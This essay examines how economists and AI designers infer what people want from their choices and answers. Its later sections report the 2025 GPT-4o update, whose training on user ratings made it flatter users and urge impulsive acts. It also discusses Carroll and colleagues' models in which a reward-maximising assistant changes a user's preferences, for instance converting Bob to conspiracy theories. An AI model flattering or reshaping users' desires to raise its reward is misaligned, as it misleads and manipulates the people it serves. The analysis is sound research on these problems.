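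Bernheim and Rangel argued in 2004 that addictive drugs cause mistaken choices. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict a reward, and drugs make it exaggerate the connection. They therefore set aside what addicts choose in the presence of those cues when judging their welfare. Bernheim warns that this evidence is specific to addiction and does not justify the same conclusion whenever people change their minds as a reward gets closer.

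This ground for exclusion assumes that an outsider can find out what a person believes about her options without relying only on her choices. It also assumes that her ultimate aims need no correction once she understands her options. Bernheim defends the second assumption by arguing that behavioural economists have found fault with people's judgements about means, but not with their judgements about what they want for its own sake. An economist who thinks that someone likes apples too much merely disagrees with that person about what makes a good life.

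Other grounds, such as consistency, give less guidance. Economists could count only choices that are consistent with one another, but any single choice is consistent with itself, so they would have to decide how wide a set of choices to consider. Ines's choices are consistent across the evenings when her phone is out, and also across the evenings when it is locked away.

In a standard model of impatience, Bernheim and Rangel try counting only the choices that settle a whole course of consumption at once. The best course is then the one the person prefers at the first moment. If this carried over to life plans, the plan Ines made first would count as the best one, but only because nobody can choose their own past, so no choice could show how her later selves would rank whole lives.

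People may also make fewer errors when they have only two options. But choices between pairs can form a cycle, as Ines's would if she never faced the walk, the game and the novel together. It is no easier to go by what she usually does, because the answer depends on whether we count evenings or circumstances. If her phone is on the table on 27 evenings out of 30, she plays the game on most evenings. But if she walks whenever the phone is in the drawer, at the office or at her sister's, she walks in most circumstances. She might also think most clearly in a rare circumstance.

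Some economists would instead model how people choose and work back to what they want, as inverse reinforcement learning does. Manzini and Mariotti argue for such models in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*. Bernheim worries that one model can have several interpretations. Suppose that, among the options that pass a threshold on one scale, people pick the one that scores highest on another. They may be taking the most noticeable option that is good enough, or the best of the options they notice. If Ines picks the game, walking could have been better under the first interpretation, but under the second, the game is the best option she noticed. Choosing between these interpretations requires a normative assumption.

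### The rational agent inside the person

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein are known for proposing nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. They want to make people better off by their own judgement. To find that judgement, they consider what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. It resembles philosophers' appeal to idealised desires, but economists intend to apply it to real data.

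Infante and colleagues test the idea with the example of Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. The manager wants to arrange the food to suit Joe's own preferences, so she needs to know what he would choose if he made no errors. They therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that his attention, information, reasoning and self-control are perfect.

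SuperReasoner knows how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But there may be no formula for weighing enjoyment against health. If his reasoning doesn't settle the trade-off, he will still feel Joe's inclination towards whichever food is more prominent, and he can follow it without making an error in reasoning. His choices will then depend on the display, like Joe's, and the manager can't learn from them which food Joe really prefers.

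She could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking wherever his reasons didn't determine one, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had held that ranking all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain many of the errors attributed to the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside comes to have complete and consistent preferences. There is little reason to expect such preferences to come from the slow, reflective system alone, which psychologists contrast with fast, automatic thinking. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to help the fast one when it runs into difficulty.

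The argument shows that removing errors need not leave a single answer, but it doesn't show that there are no errors. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when complicated tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for the same electricity. If the sight of the phone makes Ines forget that she has arranged to walk with a friend, she has made an equally clear mistake. If it only makes her give more weight to comfort and less to fresh air, she is more like SuperReasoner.

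### Replies to the criticism

Bernheim's position avoids much of this objection. He doubts that people carry "true preferences" in their heads. He thinks it more likely that they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights vary with the situation. He therefore accepts a rule that leaves some options unranked. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative has limitations too. Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021) calls Sugden's critique powerful and looks for a different normative foundation for measuring welfare without paternalism.

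*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. The paper argues that purification needs only the structural kind, so nobody has to find a perfect reasoner inside Joe. This answers the objection about psychology, but it doesn't settle which of Ines's choices is a mistake, because her choices would be coherent whether she always played or always walked.

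*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and sorts the approaches by the principle they use to infer welfare from choices. One principle is that what is better for a person does not depend on context. The other is consumer sovereignty, or deference to the person's choices. The two conflict in the case of Ines, who chooses a different evening depending on where she left her phone. The first principle implies that she chooses the worse evening for at least one location of the phone, while consumer sovereignty implies that which evening is better for her depends on where she left it.

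### Correcting attitudes to risk

Some economists have turned purification into a calculation for choices involving risk. The standard example is the Allais paradox, in a version the statistician Leonard Savage discussed. A person first chooses between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

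Expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each prize by its probability and adds up the results, cannot explain both choices. If winning nothing is worth 0, the smaller prize 1 and the larger prize v, then taking the certain sum implies that 1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so 0.11 > 0.1v. Taking the 10% chance in the second choice implies the opposite, 0.1v > 0.11.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a correction for use by professionals such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. They describe people's actual choices with cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight outcomes as if the probabilities were different from the real ones. They estimate these distorted weights from a person's answers, replace them with the real probabilities and recalculate.

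Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone treats 10% as 15%, 11% as 16% and 99% as 95%, and that v is 1.2. The first gamble seems to her worth 0.15 × 1.2 + 0.80 = 0.98, so she takes the certain sum, worth 1. In the second choice, the larger prize seems worth 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18, more than the 0.16 for the smaller prize. With the real probabilities, the first gamble is worth 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.89 = 1.01. The method therefore implies that she was wrong to take the certain $500,000.

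Infante and colleagues object that nothing shows an error in her reasoning. The researchers told her that the chance of getting nothing was 1%, and she would repeat that figure if asked. Savage came to think that his own answers, which were the usual ones, contained an error. But he kept the certain $500,000 and changed his second choice, whereas the calculation above implies that this woman should change her first.

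Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, argues that the method has problems even if expected utility theory is the right standard, prospect theory describes people accurately, and it is acceptable to help people pursue their own goals better. She doubts that the values the method extracts measure what its proponents intend. She also objects that it imposes risk neutrality. In the example, once the distorted weights are removed, only the average value of each option matters, and the woman's caution has no effect. If the woman cares about certainty for its own sake, the correction replaces one of her goals.

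### Evidence of welfare, and opportunity

Hausman has a different reason for purifying preferences. As Infante and colleagues report, he defines a preference as a person's judgement of which option is better, given everything she thinks relevant. He denies that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. But he treats preferences as evidence of welfare, because people usually have reasonable beliefs about what is good for them and take these into account. The evidence is good when the preferences are self-interested, well informed and free of distortions such as inattention, weakness of will and addiction.

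Like Pigou, Hausman can easily explain why anyone should correct for irrationality. But without some other way to assess Ines's welfare, nobody can check whether the evenings with the phone locked away are better evidence of it than the rest. Infante and colleagues also point out that, on Hausman's account, sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, so an inconsistent choice need not be distorted. Hausman replied to them, and in *'On the Econ within'* Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

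Sugden would rather do without purified preferences. Under his opportunity criterion, economists respect people's choices without asking what preferences lie behind them. Economists usually imagine advising a benevolent planner, but Sugden would have them address citizens. Citizens may know that their choices depend on context and still want officials to respect those choices. For Ines, this approach would favour keeping the game, the walk and a lockable drawer available, but it would not help a system estimate which evening is better for her.

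Infante and colleagues also allow a more modest use of corrected figures. A doctor who needs consistent numbers might adjust a patient's answers, much as a researcher mapping unemployment has to choose one address for a person with two homes. Neither has to claim that the result was true all along. The designers of an AI system could likewise make its model of Ines consistent, as long as nobody treated the result as what she really wants.

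### Life plans that are irrational but not mistaken

Bernheim and Rangel allow an option to be a whole course of events, so their rule can in principle compare life plans. Suppose that in version A, Ines knows what walking every street involves and chooses it over any other use of her weekends, whatever the circumstances. The rule then ranks her project above the alternatives. Bernheim's definition wouldn't exclude her choices, even though she can't give a reason for them, because she hasn't misunderstood anything. Thaler and Sunstein's test would also count the plan unless more information, attention or self-control would change her mind.

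In version B, she is wrong about what finishing will bring. By Bernheim's definition, her plan is a mistake if she would drop it on learning the truth. If she would carry on because she has come to love the walking, she has made the right choice, though she based it on a false belief.

In version C, she might choose to stay when she is out with her map and to leave when she is filling in visa forms. The rule would then rank neither life above the other. An economist looking for purified preferences would have to treat one of her choices as an error, even if she fully understood both lives each time she chose.

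All of these methods can therefore avoid calling an irrational life plan a mistake, but Bernheim and Rangel's does so without identifying the plan as irrational, because it tests only whether Ines understood her options. Hausman separates preference from welfare, so he could say that she reasoned badly when she made the plan but benefits from carrying it out. He would need evidence of that benefit other than her preference, because on his view a distorted preference is a poor guide to welfare.

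People also seldom choose between whole lives, so a system would have to predict most of the choices the rule requires. Bernheim would let it use what people say about their lives and feelings to make those predictions, provided it treated their answers as clues to what they would choose rather than as direct measurements of their welfare.

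## What people say they want compared with what they choose

A system could also ask people what they want. If Ines said she would rather walk than play her phone game, the designers might not need a temptation term or a rule about which evenings to count. But they would still have to decide when to believe her, since Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to what people say as well as what they do. So asking helps only if the assumptions needed to interpret what people say are safer than those needed to model how they choose.

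### What testimony assumes

A system that relies on Ines's answers has to assume that she is sincere. But she might say she prefers walking because it sounds healthier, or answer quickly to get the questions over with. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. When the researchers later asked the student participants about their answers, 20% said they had tried to make the two answers agree.

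The system also has to assume that she knows herself. When she says whether she wants to emigrate, she is partly predicting what life abroad would be like for her, and she may never have lived abroad. Even her answer about last night depends on what she remembers and how well she understands why she picked up the phone.

Ines's standards must also stay fairly stable from one question to the next. Benjamin and colleagues asked students to compare options on twelve aspects of life, such as health, social status and their own happiness. Some students saw the list in reverse order. In both orders, the aspects near the top did more to explain what students said they would choose. If a system asked Ines about her health before asking about her evenings, she might judge the evenings by how much exercise she got.

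Comparing people's scores also assumes that they use the scale in the same way. If Ines rates her life at 6 and her sister rates hers at 8, the sister may be more satisfied, or she may just give higher numbers. Such differences matter less when one person compares two options for herself. Benjamin and colleagues asked for comparisons like this, and they warn that ordinary survey scores may track people's preferences less closely than the study's results suggest.

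Researchers can test some of these assumptions by changing the order of the questions, asking again a month later, or comparing a forecast with what happened. It is harder to test whether Ines values walking or merely says so, because they would need other evidence of what she values.

### What life-satisfaction surveys measure

Plant gives the usual wording of the life-satisfaction question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The answer is a judgement, whereas other surveys measure people's feelings or how meaningful they find their lives. In one method for measuring feelings, people divide the previous day into episodes and recall how they felt during each.

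People in a small town may lead pleasant lives and still be dissatisfied because they long for the city. Despite its name, the *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by life satisfaction, so these people would lower their country's score even if they felt cheerful most of the day.

Policymakers often prefer the life-satisfaction question because it is cheap to ask, has many past answers for comparison, and lets people judge their own lives. The UK Treasury uses it as its main measure when appraising policies by their effect on welfare. Plant rejects the life-satisfaction theory but still thinks the scores capture something important about how people's lives are going.

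Economists use such scores to estimate what people would choose if they knew how their choices would turn out. Suppose an extra $10,000 a year goes with a rise of 0.1 points in life satisfaction, and a commute one hour shorter goes with a rise of 0.2. The shorter commute then seems to be worth $20,000 a year. This inference assumes that people choose whatever they expect to satisfy them most, an assumption that Benjamin and colleagues tested.

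### Choosing the less happy option

The survey covered 2,699 people in the United States. Of these, 1,066 were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 were a representative sample of adults interviewed by telephone, and 633 were students at Cornell University. A typical question described two jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 and left time for 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

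People's forecasts matched their stated choices 83% of the time. Among the Denver patients, the two matched 89% of the time when the question was about life satisfaction and 83% when it was about happiness. So a forecast of life satisfaction is a fairly good guide to what people say they would choose, though the choices in the study were hypothetical.

Agreement varied widely between decisions. The table gives results for the Cornell students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

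| Decision | Chose what they expected to make them happier | Most common exception |
|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | No clear pattern |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | Expected to be happier with more sleep, chose the income (23%) |
| A highly selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | Expected to be happier at the sociable college, chose the selective one (22%) |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | Expected to be happier following the passion, chose the career (35%) |

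The last two decisions are about life plans. The researchers included them because other students had listed similar decisions among the most important they had made. A system that used predicted happiness as a proxy for what people want would infer their preferences well when they choose between fruits but poorly when they choose between careers.

These students may have been making a mistake, or they may have wanted something besides happiness. Benjamin and colleagues found support for the second explanation. With predicted happiness held constant, students were more likely to choose an option if they expected it to give them a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor of their choices. When the researchers asked the students whether any choice they had made against their predicted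 happiness was a mistake, only 7% said yes.

In the same survey, 23% said they would regret such a choice, so at least 16% expected to regret a choice they did not call a mistake. A system that treated Ines's regret about the phone game as proof of an error would assume a connection between regret and error that many of these students did not make.

Some psychologists disagree with the students, who denied that they had made a mistake. Christopher Hsee, who ran similar experiments earlier, interprets choices against predicted happiness as mistakes. He thinks people give too much weight to reasons that seem sensible, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. The survey cannot settle this because it did not compare the students' predictions with how happy they later became. The students' denial cannot settle it either, because its reliability depends on the self-knowledge that Hsee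 doubts.

The disagreement affects the commuting calculation. In all seven scenarios that set more money against something else, people favoured the money more often when they chose than when they predicted their happiness. If they choose as though $10,000 were worth 0.2 points of satisfaction, they would give up only $10,000 for the shorter commute instead of $20,000. The $20,000 figure is better if they overrate money by mistake, but the $10,000 figure is better if they want money for reasons unrelated to satisfaction.

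The researchers also asked some respondents which option they would *want themselves* to choose. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they said they would choose. That looks more like weakness of will, since these people expected to act against a preference about their own conduct. But weakness of will doesn't explain the main result, because purpose, family and the other factors still helped to predict choices when the researchers left these cases out.

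So the study mostly shows conflicts between real desires, in which people knowingly give up some happiness for other things they care about. For a desire theorist, the student who takes the practical career may be doing well by her own standard even if she ends up less happy. If Ines were asked about her project in version A, she might likewise say that finishing the streets would not make her happier but that she would choose to finish them anyway. Her first answer would not show that she does not want to finish.

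### Limits that people set for themselves

An experiment on smartphones is a closer parallel to Ines's phone game. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded how long 1,933 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers between spring and summer 2020. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly everyone else said they used them too much and, on average, wanted to cut their use by about a third.

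The researchers randomly chose some participants to receive a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. The tool was optional, but in the last weeks of the experiment, 78% of those who had it still had limits low enough to restrict their normal use. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

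They did not always keep to their own limits. Doing so would have cut their phone use by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because the tool let most people "snooze" a limit and carry on, usually after a short wait.

Many participants kept their limits for weeks but sometimes overrode them, which suggests that they still wanted both to use their phones less and to look at them. A change of mind does not explain this pattern well, because someone who had decided that an hour on Facebook was fine after all would raise the limit or remove it.

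Mistaken beliefs explain only a little of the gap between what people say they want and what they choose. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future phone use by an average of about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Bernheim would call their phone use a mistake only if they misunderstood what they were choosing, and on average they had a good idea of how long they would spend on their phones.

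Another part of the experiment gave clearer evidence of an error, because participants understood how their habits worked but mostly failed to act on that knowledge. They received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to a maximum. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped. They had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. They had also known about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn. But they cut down by only about 5 minutes a day beforehand, roughly 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes habits fully into account.

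To estimate how much phone use came from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues used a model with a temptation term like the one the designers added for Ines. Before the day comes, a person values an amount of phone use *x* at u(x). When the time comes, she chooses as though its value were

u(x) + γx

where γ is the strength of the temptation. According to the model, participants would spend 48 minutes less a day on these apps, or 31% less, if γ were zero. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because using a phone less today also weakens the habit tomorrow.

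The model treats the earlier valuation as what the person wants and γ as interference. Someone who thinks people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close could accept all the data and conclude that participants set their limits too low. Participants' willingness to pay for the tool is some evidence against this view, but they decided that in advance too. The experiment shows a conflict between two real desires, and the 48 minutes count as excess only if the advance desire takes priority.

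The average also hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 60 minutes for another 32%. An AI system that assumed the average temptation for everyone would badly overcorrect for the first group and undercorrect for the second. The system would learn more about Ines by offering her a limit and seeing whether she keeps it than by relying on the average.

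The participants were volunteers, and the pandemic had kept many of them at home. The surveys also walked them through setting limits, so simply offering the tool might have had less effect. Participants who had just told a researcher that they wanted to use their phones less may also have felt some pressure to set a limit, although that would not easily explain why they kept it for weeks.

A time limit that someone keeps for weeks expresses a desire about how she spends her days in general, which Parfit could count as a modest global desire, whereas the urge to check Instagram is local. But the experiment provides little evidence about anyone's larger plans. Neither the limits nor the payments significantly changed people's reported happiness or life satisfaction, though people did report less compulsive phone use, and those who received payments also reported better concentration. A general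 question about life may miss gains of this size, or the gains may matter only to the part of life the limits covered. A system that relied only on life-satisfaction scores would have little reason to offer Ines a limit, even if she wanted one and would pay for it.

### When staying longer means enjoying it less

An online platform usually sees what people click on and how long they stay, but not what they wanted beforehand. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might assume the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

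In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, called system 1 and system 2. After each post or video, the impulsive side automatically continues to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise, the thoughtful side decides whether to leave. After each item, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items give it nothing, and the user loses time she could have spent on something else.

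In the phone game, with invented numbers, each round is worth 2 to Ines until she has had enough and nothing after that, and she could get 1 from spending the same time on something else. If *q* is 0.8, she plays an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds that she wants, and gains 5. If *p* is 0.5, she plays an average of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 more round on impulse, and loses 1. On average, she plays 6 rounds and the session is worth 4 to her.

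A designer could lengthen the session to 9 rounds in two ways. Making the game more interesting, so that *q* rises to 0.875, gives the player 8 rounds that she wants and 1 that she doesn't, and the session is worth 7. Making it harder to stop playing, so that *p* rises to 0.8, gives her 5 rounds that she wants and 4 that she doesn't, and the session is worth 1. The designer would see 9 rounds in both cases. If *p* rose to 0.9, the session's value would be negative, and her thoughtful side, foreseeing this, would delete the game. A company that kept making the game harder to stop playing could therefore see sessions grow longer and longer until its keenest players suddenly left.

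The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, not to profit, but it harms them because it assumes that people do what they want. The model cannot show that the impulsive rounds are mistakes, because Kleinberg and colleagues decided in advance to treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the person's actual ones. They acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. The model also covers only sessions on a platform, so applying it to life plans would need further argument.

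In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how far this happens on Twitter, using 806 users recruited in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed and the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted what the user would reply to, share or linger on. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

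Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the plain chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical spread in the ratings). But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so it kept them there partly with political tweets they said they would rather not see.

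Users may have acted on impulse against their own judgement, but the study did not record whether each user lingered on the tweets she later rejected. It compared the algorithm's selection with users' ratings, so it shows that the two differed but not what any one user was thinking. A user might reply angrily to a tweet because she thinks someone should, and still wish there were fewer such tweets. Her two desires would conflict, but she would not be making a mistake.

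Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that each user said they wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Reflection did not remove political bias from what people wanted, and may have strengthened it. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with more might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

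These ratings reflect people's local desires about single tweets, or at most their wishes for the feed as a whole. A person's considered view of her feed can still be unfair or badly informed, so following considered judgements is not enough to correct for irrationality.

### The GPT-4o update

The ratings people give an AI assistant's answers as they read them may have the same problem as clicks and time spent. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

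OpenAI had trained the model with several reward signals, which are scores used to make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so training on them probably made the model even more agreeable.

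Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had set up a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

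OpenAI's account does not show that users who liked the flattery at first came to dislike it later. It gives no figures for how the people who clicked thumbs-up judged the same answers afterwards, or how the advice turned out for them. The expert testers were different people, and they judged the model partly by OpenAI's own guidelines for its behaviour. To find out whether users had changed their minds, researchers would have to show them the same conversations again some weeks later. Identifying users' mistakes would also require checking what they believed when they gave the ratings.

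Some of the ratings probably rested on mistakes. Someone who asks whether her business plan is sound usually wants to know the answer. If the assistant praises a bad plan and she believes the praise, her thumbs-up reflects a false belief that she got an accurate assessment. But someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort, know she is getting it, and rate the response highly for that reason. Another person may want both comfort and the truth, and a single click cannot record how she weighs one against the other.

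After the update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. This gives testers' judgement more weight relative to users' immediate reactions, so somebody has to decide what counts as good behaviour. The company's guidelines discourage sycophancy. That rule is easy to defend when a user presents a business plan, but harder to defend when a user knowingly wants comfort.

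Unlike the Twitter ratings, the ratings of ChatGPT could concern people's life plans. OpenAI reports that people had come to use it for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. But each rating is still of a single answer. If Ines in version B described her project to a sycophantic assistant and it called her inspiring, she might well click thumbs-up. The click would show that she enjoyed the encouragement, but not whether she would still want to walk every street once she knew there was no prize.

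The encouragement might also make her more committed to the walk. If a researcher asked her a month later how she wanted her life to go, she might sincerely describe a plan that the assistant had helped strengthen. A later answer is usually better than an immediate rating because she has had time to think, but if she did much of that thinking with the assistant, it is weaker evidence of what she wanted before the encouragement.

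## What an AI assistant should do about a plan that looks irrational

An assistant may strengthen Ines's attachment to her project by praising it, or weaken that attachment by repeatedly mentioning better uses for a weekend. Whether it should do either depends only partly on how good the project is for her, because being sure that a friend would be better off without a hobby doesn't by itself give someone the right to hide the equipment.

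### A bad plan and permission to interfere

A judgement about welfare compares how Ines's life would go with the plan and without it. Permission concerns who may choose between those lives and how far others may influence the choice. Autonomy, a person's authority to run their own life, bears mainly on permission. Plant discussed a different authority, over what counts as a good life for oneself. Ines could lack that authority and be wrong about what is good for her, but still be the one entitled to decide.

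Suppose an assistant estimates Ines's welfare over the next ten years at 50 if she spends her weekends walking the streets and 60 if she joins a hiking club. If her welfare is its only aim, it has a reason to get her into the club by any method that works, including planning dull routes until she gives up walking the streets. But if her weekends are hers to decide, the estimate still gives it a reason to mention the club, and then to plan good routes if she isn't interested.

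Some reasons for restraint are based on welfare. The estimate could easily be off by more than 10, and Ines may strongly want to run her own life, in which case steering her frustrates a desire that counts toward the total. These reasons weaken as forecasts improve, or if she doesn't much mind being steered, but a right to decide does not. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes rights as claims that resist aggregation and mark out things that nobody may do to a person. It also cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Ines's walking harms nobody else, so under this principle she should be free to do it even if it is bad for her.

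Mill's principle supports leaving Ines free more clearly than helping her, since a friend may decline to come along. But people may come to rely on an assistant for much of what they do. If it helped only with plans it rated highly, it would have a lot of power over which plans they could carry out.

People also need some understanding of a decision to make it for themselves. Telling Ines in version B that there is no prize leaves the decision with her and gives her information she needs to make it. Stopping the woman who reaches for bleach doesn't overrule her either, because she wants water.

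### What the theories imply for each plan

An assistant can help with a person's plan, inform her about it, or ask her about what she wants. It can also steer her, which here means changing what she does or wants by other means, such as withholding help or arranging her options. The last column of the table assumes that Ines has the right to decide.

| Theory | Plan | What the assistant would infer | What it had to assume | What it should do |
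|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual-desire | A | Walking benefits her as much as it appeals to her, less its costs to her other desires | That it attracts her and is more than a habit | Help |
| Actual-desire | B | Finishing may disappoint her, but walks that she enjoys still count | Why she walks and how she would take the news | Inform her, then help if she goes on |
| Actual-desire | C | The better life is the one with the higher total | What she would want in each life, and how strongly | Question her, share the forecast, help with her choice |
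| Life-plan | A | The project counts in full | That it is a settled desire about her life | Help |
| Life-plan | B | The plan counts as it stands, or only if she would keep it knowing the truth | Which version of the theory is right, and whether the prize is essential to the plan | Inform her, then help with the plan she keeps |
| Life-plan | C | One plan will fail, and the better life is the one she would favour more while leading it | How she would feel about lives she has not led | Question her, then help with her choice |
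| Idealising | A | The project counts if she would still want it after vividly imagining the alternatives | That an informed desire needs no reason behind it | Offer information, then help |
| Idealising | B | The plan counts only if her informed self would want her to keep it | At what point in her life to correct the belief | Inform her, then help if she goes on |
| Idealising | C | Her informed self would drop or postpone one plan, but consistency does not show which | In what order she learns the facts, and how to settle disagreements among her informed selves | Question her and describe both lives fairly |

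The theories differ more in what the assistant has to assume than in what it should do. In version A, even a theorist who thinks the walking doesn't make Ines better off could want the assistant to help, because how she spends her weekends is up to her.

The last column would be different if Ines had no right to decide. In version C, an assistant that cared only about the total would push her to emigrate if its forecast favoured that life. In version B, it might keep quiet. Ines may enjoy looking forward to the prize so much at weekends that this outweighs both her unmet desire for it and her disappointment at the end. Silence would then be better for her on the actual-desire theory. The case for telling her rests on her right to decide, knowing the facts, whether to spend years on this.

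Ines's right to decide gives the assistant less guidance when she makes two conflicting decisions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Ines could likewise ask in the morning for a lock on her phone game and demand the game back at night.

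Both requests are hers, so respect for autonomy does not settle which one the assistant should follow. But her morning request gives the assistant permission to get in her way, which it would not have merely because it thought poorly of the game. A short delay before unlocking, like the snooze in the smartphone experiment, would give some weight to each request.

### When the assistant changes what a person wants

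Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

Standard methods give a person one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on her state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action can then get different scores, depending on which state of mind evaluates it. One natural rule scores each moment by what the person wants at that moment:

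total = value of step 1 by her wants at step 1 + value of step 2 by her wants at step 2 + …

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. That exposure makes him a believer, so every later one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the system breaks even after two exposures and is ahead after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

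Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which the system can permanently change what a person wants. If the change would allow the person to be more satisfied, on average over the long run, than they could be without it, a system that follows this rule and plans far enough ahead will make the change.

Another rule, judging everything by what the person wants at the end, gives the system a reason to convert Bob in a single step. Training on human ratings resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

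A rule that judges everything by what the person wants at the start ignores any later change of mind. If Bob starts as a believer and happens to lose interest, the system will try to convert him back. The rule can also work against the wants it is supposed to serve. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he became.

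A system could instead look only one step ahead, but then it may serve clickbait, which pleases people now and makes them trust the system less later. Or its designers could choose one reward function as the correct one. Carroll and colleagues count both coherent extrapolated volition and corrections for cognitive bias as versions of this approach. It requires someone to decide which function is correct, and Derek's case shows that even a fixed standard can lead a system to change people in ways they later judge to be for the worse.

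Their own proposal permits a course of action only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate it at least as highly as having no system at all. Among the permitted courses, the system then avoids any that it could replace with one the person would rate higher in some state of mind and lower in none. In version C, such an assistant could probably remind Ines to renew her passport, but it could not help with her visa if the Ines who stays would rather it had done nothing. For Bob, the only permitted course is to leave him alone.

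These deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often deployed systems change people in this way. The rules also can't directly express a person's wish about which desires to have, though such a wish would often settle the matter. The mathematics doesn't identify which changes are bad, either. A reluctant pupil who comes to love the piano could have the same pattern of scores as Bob, but few people would say her teacher manipulated her.

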